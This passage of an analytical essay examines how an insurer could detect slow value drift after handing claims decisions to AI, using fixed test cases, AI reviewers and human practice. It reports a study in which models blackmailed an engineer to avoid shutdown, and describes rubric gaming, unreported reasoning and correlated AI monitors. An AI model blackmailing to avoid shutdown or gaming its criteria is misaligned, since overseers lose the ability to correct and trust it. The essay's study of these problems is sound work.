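The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also criticised the widespread belief that shuttle flights had become routine. It thought people believed this partly because those involved were so skilled and dedicated that they "made it look easy". Software that made no mistakes had similarly reassured the accounting firm's managers. But the board linked the accident to politics and to NASA's budgets, history and culture, so the accident does not show what contracting out alone did to the agency's oversight.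 Kettl later listed NASA among the agencies that had improved their contract management, which suggests that agencies can rebuild at least some of this ability.

### Buyers who respond to the risk

*Contract–Management Capacity in Municipal and County Governments* analysed data on contracting by American local governments and found that they invest in managing contracts in response to internal and external threats. This counts against the idea that a buyer's judgment must decline once the buyer stops doing the work.

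It is weaker evidence about how well those governments judge, because a government can spend more on oversight without being good at it. Governments can also respond only to threats they have noticed. A council might hire more inspectors after a contractor left rubbish in the streets, but it would have less reason to do so if the contractor slowly became less patient with elderly residents on the phone.

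### How far contractors resemble AI

An insurer that gave its claims work to an outside firm would face much of the same problem as one that gave it to an AI. It would have to describe what it wanted, including things it had never needed to put into words, and then judge finished letters without having seen the choices behind them. Kettl's three tasks and ONR's questions would apply to both.

But an insurer that regretted using the outside firm could hire some of its handlers, who would have been settling claims every day. They would not know about the dishwasher, but they would know how to price a rotted floor and could learn the rest from the owners. An insurer that had used an AI would have to find experienced handlers elsewhere. ONR tells companies to consider how scarce a contractor's skills are and how easily they could find replacements. An insurer might find plenty of experienced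 handlers this year but very few in ten years if its competitors had also handed their claims to AI.

Contractors also change more slowly than AI systems can. A firm that wanted to refuse more claims would have to instruct its staff, some of whom might object or mention it to someone at the insurer. A new version of an AI system could change every decision overnight, without any staff who might alert the insurer. But the insurer could also use the system's speed to test the new version before accepting it, by running last year's claims through it and comparing the results. Asking a firm of human handlers to do the same would be very expensive.

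A buyer who doubts one contractor can ask a rival for a second opinion. A buyer of AI can also ask a rival model, at very little cost, but the second opinion may be less independent than it looks. MacKenzie notes that even programs written by separate programmers sometimes contain equivalent logical errors. Two AI models trained on much the same text could both tend to read policies strictly, so the insurer might be too easily reassured when they agree. Both models would also lack the reason the owners once paid for an old leak behind a dishwasher, unless someone at the insurer could still explain it.

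## Whether written standards and deliberate practice can make up for the loss

The insurer could have written down why its owners paid for the floor behind the dishwasher. If it recorded its reasons for every exception and kept the files, it might not need anyone who remembers them. This is the strongest reply to the worry about fading judgment, because memory is an unreliable way to preserve a standard. Handlers retire, and those who stay may come to see the AI's refusals as normal. A document keeps the same wording for decades, and an AI reviewer could compare every decision with it, while a busy handler might open one file in ten.

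Experts can also be inconsistent over just a few weeks. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas twice, typically 23 days apart. The researchers did not know in advance that one idea would appear both times. Their two ratings of it had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 is perfect consistency. A researcher's score would have had to change by more than 4.4 points out of 10 before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed.

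Despite the paper's title, this looks more like inconsistency than drift. The average score rose by only 0.44 points, which could be chance, and the researchers kept giving similar weight to qualities such as originality and feasibility. The insurer could reduce inconsistency by averaging several people's decisions, but this would not remove any bias they share.

### A fixed set of past claims

Deciding old cases again can show whether a standard has moved. Suppose the insurer's owners decide 200 doubtful claims in January, refusing 40 and paying 160. Each quarter, the insurer removes the owners' decisions from the files and has the current AI system decide the same claims.

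Suppose too that the refusal rate for new doubtful claims rises by 3 percentage points a quarter. The system may have become harsher, or a hard winter may have brought in more claims for old leaks. The fixed claims distinguish these explanations:

| Month | Refusal rate, new claims | Refusals among the 200 if the system has changed | Refusals among the 200 if only the claims have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
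| January | 20% | 40 | 40 |
| April | 23% | 46 | 40 |
| July | 26% | 52 | 40 |
| October | 29% | 58 | 40 |

If the system has changed and by October refuses 18 claims that the owners would have paid, anyone can open those files. The January answers stay fixed, so comparing the October decisions with them can reveal a slow drift that a reviewer might never notice if their sense of what is normal shifted with the refusals.

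*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested fixed cases on a related problem. Companies often use one AI model to score another's work, and the supplier may update the scoring model without telling them. Li kept a set of answers that people had already scored and had the current model score one of them again for every five new items. When Li switched to a newer and slightly more lenient model, a set of 200 answers revealed the change in all 60 runs, while a set of 50, rescored a quarter as often, revealed it in only four. So the insurer would probably need hundreds of claims.

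Frequent checks can also raise false alarms. When Li repeated an ordinary statistical test after every new score, it signalled a change in 75% of runs where nothing had changed. In Li's own method, an imaginary gambler starts with one coin and keeps betting that the model has changed. If it hasn't, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 100 coins, which would trigger a false alarm, is at most 1 in 100, however long the gambler plays. Li ran ten of these tests at once, one for each direction of change on five criteria, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10%.

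Li's models changed in a single step. A slow drift would take longer to detect because each early check would show only a small difference.

### Criteria that people form while grading

The fixed claims record what the owners wanted in 200 cases. To review other claims, the insurer also needs a general standard, which is hard to write in full beforehand. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine people set criteria for an AI that picked out names from tweets. The participants worked out their criteria by grading the AI's answers, even though they needed criteria to grade them.

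Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers. Participants also changed what existing criteria meant. Two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most entries were proper nouns. All nine had a rule against hashtags, but they disagreed about what it required. Given "#Nike", one participant wanted the AI to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol.

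The study was small, but later work builds on its main finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), which presents a tool for scoring text with AI, adds that scoring rules must cover every case, so they become more complex as the cases become more varied. The insurer's rule about doubtful claims has the same weakness as the hashtag rule, since it doesn't settle what to do about the landlord with forty flats. The owners would have to keep deciding hard cases and adding their reasons to the standard. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria may never fully settle, and compare the situation to a court of law.

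This makes value drift harder to recognise. The participants who moved from "all" to "most" may have discovered what they had wanted from the start, or they may have lowered their standard to suit what the AI produced. The study can't distinguish the two. If the insurer's owners decided each new case before seeing the AI's answer, they would at least have a first opinion to compare with any later one.

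The meaning of a written standard can also shift during an AI's training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn to satisfy the letter of a criterion while violating its spirit. It proposes scoring a fixed set of responses at the start and again later, then calculating

drift = 1 − correlation between the two sets of scores

This formula would miss one of the insurer's main problems. If a reviewer scored every refusal 10 points more leniently than before, the scores would keep the same order and spacing, so the correlation would still be 1 and the measured drift would be 0. To detect this shift, the insurer would also have to compare average scores, as Li did.

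Criteria can fail without any drift if people apply them in the wrong setting. *LLJ Cards* (2026), which offers guidance on using AI models as judges, recommends checking whether a criterion's original context affects its use elsewhere. For example, rules written for family homes may not suit the landlord.

### Written principles and an AI's conduct

Even a good standard helps only if the AI follows it. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how much such principles change what a model does. They gave older Claude models fictional dilemmas, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

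Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues expect more documents to reduce it further.

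These results suggest that the insurer should record the owners' reasons as well as their decisions. They also show a risk in testing with a fixed set of claims, because training on cases like those in the test improved the test results without improving behaviour on separate audits. If the insurer's 200 claims ended up in the system's training data, the system could decide all of them correctly every quarter while moving away from the owners' standards on other claims. The insurer should keep the set private and hold some claims back for occasional use.

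Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model may be able to recite a constitution without acting on it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. Lindsey also worries that more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the reasons in a refusal letter may be a poor guide to why the system refused.

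Blackmail is also much easier to recognise than a slight lack of generosity. A model could behave perfectly in all these dilemmas and still interpret insurance policies more strictly than the owners would like.

### AI reviewers that share the drift

Agreement between the insurer's claims system and its AI reviewer may mean little, as with second opinions from rival models. If both used the same underlying model, one update could make both stricter. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that chains of AI judges can become more consistent with one another while moving away from human judgment. A shared preference, such as one for fluent writing over accuracy, can grow stronger along the chain.

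In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use "cognitive monoculture" to mean relying on too few underlying models. They worry that one fault could then cause failures in many places. Buying the AI reviewer from another supplier would reduce this risk, but someone would still have to compare both systems' output with decisions the owners had made themselves.

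The insurer would need to test the two systems separately. The claims system should decide the old claims again, while the reviewer should assess a fixed set of finished refusals. Otherwise, the insurer might misidentify which one had changed, and might replace a sound claims system while keeping the faulty reviewer. In one of Li's experiments, the scoring model became much harsher while the product stayed the same. With only 50 fixed answers, the method wrongly attributed the lower scores to the product in 48 of 60 runs. It never made that mistake with 200 answers that were rescored more often.

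### Who may change the standard

Testing a system on a fixed set of claims cannot show whether a change in its decisions is wrong. Suppose leak alarms become common, and the owners decide not to pay customers who ignored one for a month. If the system followed this decision, its answers would differ from some of the January answers, so it would seem to have drifted.

The insurer therefore needs a rule about who can change those answers. Rozenshtein (*The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, 2026) points out that Claude's constitution gives final authority to Anthropic's "legitimate decision-making processes" and ranks the company above the businesses and individuals who use Claude. At the insurer, final authority belongs to the owners. If the claims department could update the answers with its own recent decisions, it might make months of drift the official standard.

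The owners could instead decide the old claims again, without seeing the AI's answers. The insurer would keep the old and new answers, with dates and reasons. If the owners changed 12 of the 200 answers, nine of them because of leak alarms, they would have to explain the other three. The Duke study suggests that some changes would come from inconsistency alone, so several owners should decide each claim.

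Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that people would need to be able to judge whether AI's work serves their aims even if AI did every task perfectly, because doing a task well gives a system no authority to decide what the task is for. Institutions therefore need people who can set, question and revise goals, and who get regular practice at it. Margondai and colleagues also want people's work to shift towards specifying and checking what AI does, but they find little sign of this shift in labour-market data so far.

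### Ways to keep people in practice

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They and the DeepMind team propose several remedies, though neither paper tests them. At the insurer, they might work like this:

| Proposal | What the insurer would do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Slip known bad refusals into the files and count how many handlers catch | Staff surveillance, and handlers who look only for the planted kind |
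| Reserved work | Have handlers settle some claims without AI | Slower, more expensive claims |
| Rotation | Move handlers between tasks, or between work with and without AI | More training and handovers |
| Assignment by skill | Give junior staff claims just beyond their current ability, with less AI help as they improve | Senior staff's time, and detailed records of each junior's progress |

Tomašev and colleagues describe the drawbacks of reserving work for people as "minor inefficiencies". If the insurer received 4,000 doubtful claims a month and reserved 5% of them, its handlers would settle 200. At two hours each, these would take 400 hours a month, the work of about two and a half full-time employees. With 20 handlers, each would settle ten claims a month, and nobody knows whether that would be enough to keep their judgment sharp.

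Related evidence on practice is mixed. Students who alternated between a slide rule and an automated tool lost almost as much skill as those who used the tool for all three middle sessions. Japanese doctors who moved between rooms with and without AI showed no decline. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instruments did no better when they met new faults. All of these tasks had factual answers, so the results are weak evidence about whether practice preserves a sense of what an owner wants.

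For junior staff, the best supporting evidence comes from the school maths experiment, in which an AI tutor that gave hints avoided the loss seen with an ordinary chat assistant. A trainee handler might also learn more from hints than from finished decisions. But if the AI also marked the trainee's work, the trainee would learn the AI's standard, including any drift in it, so senior handlers or the owners would have to do the marking.

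### Which measures would reveal slow drift

Planted errors usually test whether people catch discrete mistakes, such as a false date or a clause that does not exist. To test for drift, the insurer would have to plant refusals that contain no factual errors but go against the owners' wishes to different degrees.

It could write several versions of the kitchen-floor claim, in which the customer had smelled damp for a week, a month, six months or two years. Suppose the owners would pay the first three. A handler who objected to refusing all three in January, but only the first in December, would have moved away from the owners' standard or become more reluctant to object. That handler might still catch as many false dates as before. Nobody has yet shown how well such a test works.

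Claims reserved for handlers could reveal drift as well as provide practice. If the insurer chose these claims at random, they should resemble the ones the AI decided. Suppose handlers refused 20% of their claims and the AI refused 29%. With 200 reserved claims a month, chance would typically move the handlers' rate by about 3 points, so the 9-point gap would stand out within a month. A 3-point gap would take about nine months to detect with similar confidence, because detecting a gap one-third the size takes nine times as many claims.

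This comparison fails if the handlers' standard has moved with the AI's, because both groups would refuse about the same share. The fixed claims would still reveal the change. Rotation might also help, although Mitchell and colleagues propose it mainly to prevent fatigue and overreliance on AI. A handler who returned after six months in another department might still judge refusals by the older standard and notice that the letters had become harsher. Assigning claims by skill could help junior staff develop judgment, but it would not reveal drift unless someone compared their decisions with the owners'.

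Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people spend on each review and how often they disagree with the AI. These figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If a handler objects less often, the handler may have stopped thinking, or the AI may have improved.

The figures matter more if the AI learns from its reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired people approve work that sounds confident and is easy to skim, and developers treat the approvals as a sign of success. Training then encourages more work of that kind, which people examine even less. An insurer that trained its system on handlers' approvals could cause the drift it had hired them to catch. It would need to check those approvals against the owners' decisions before training on them.
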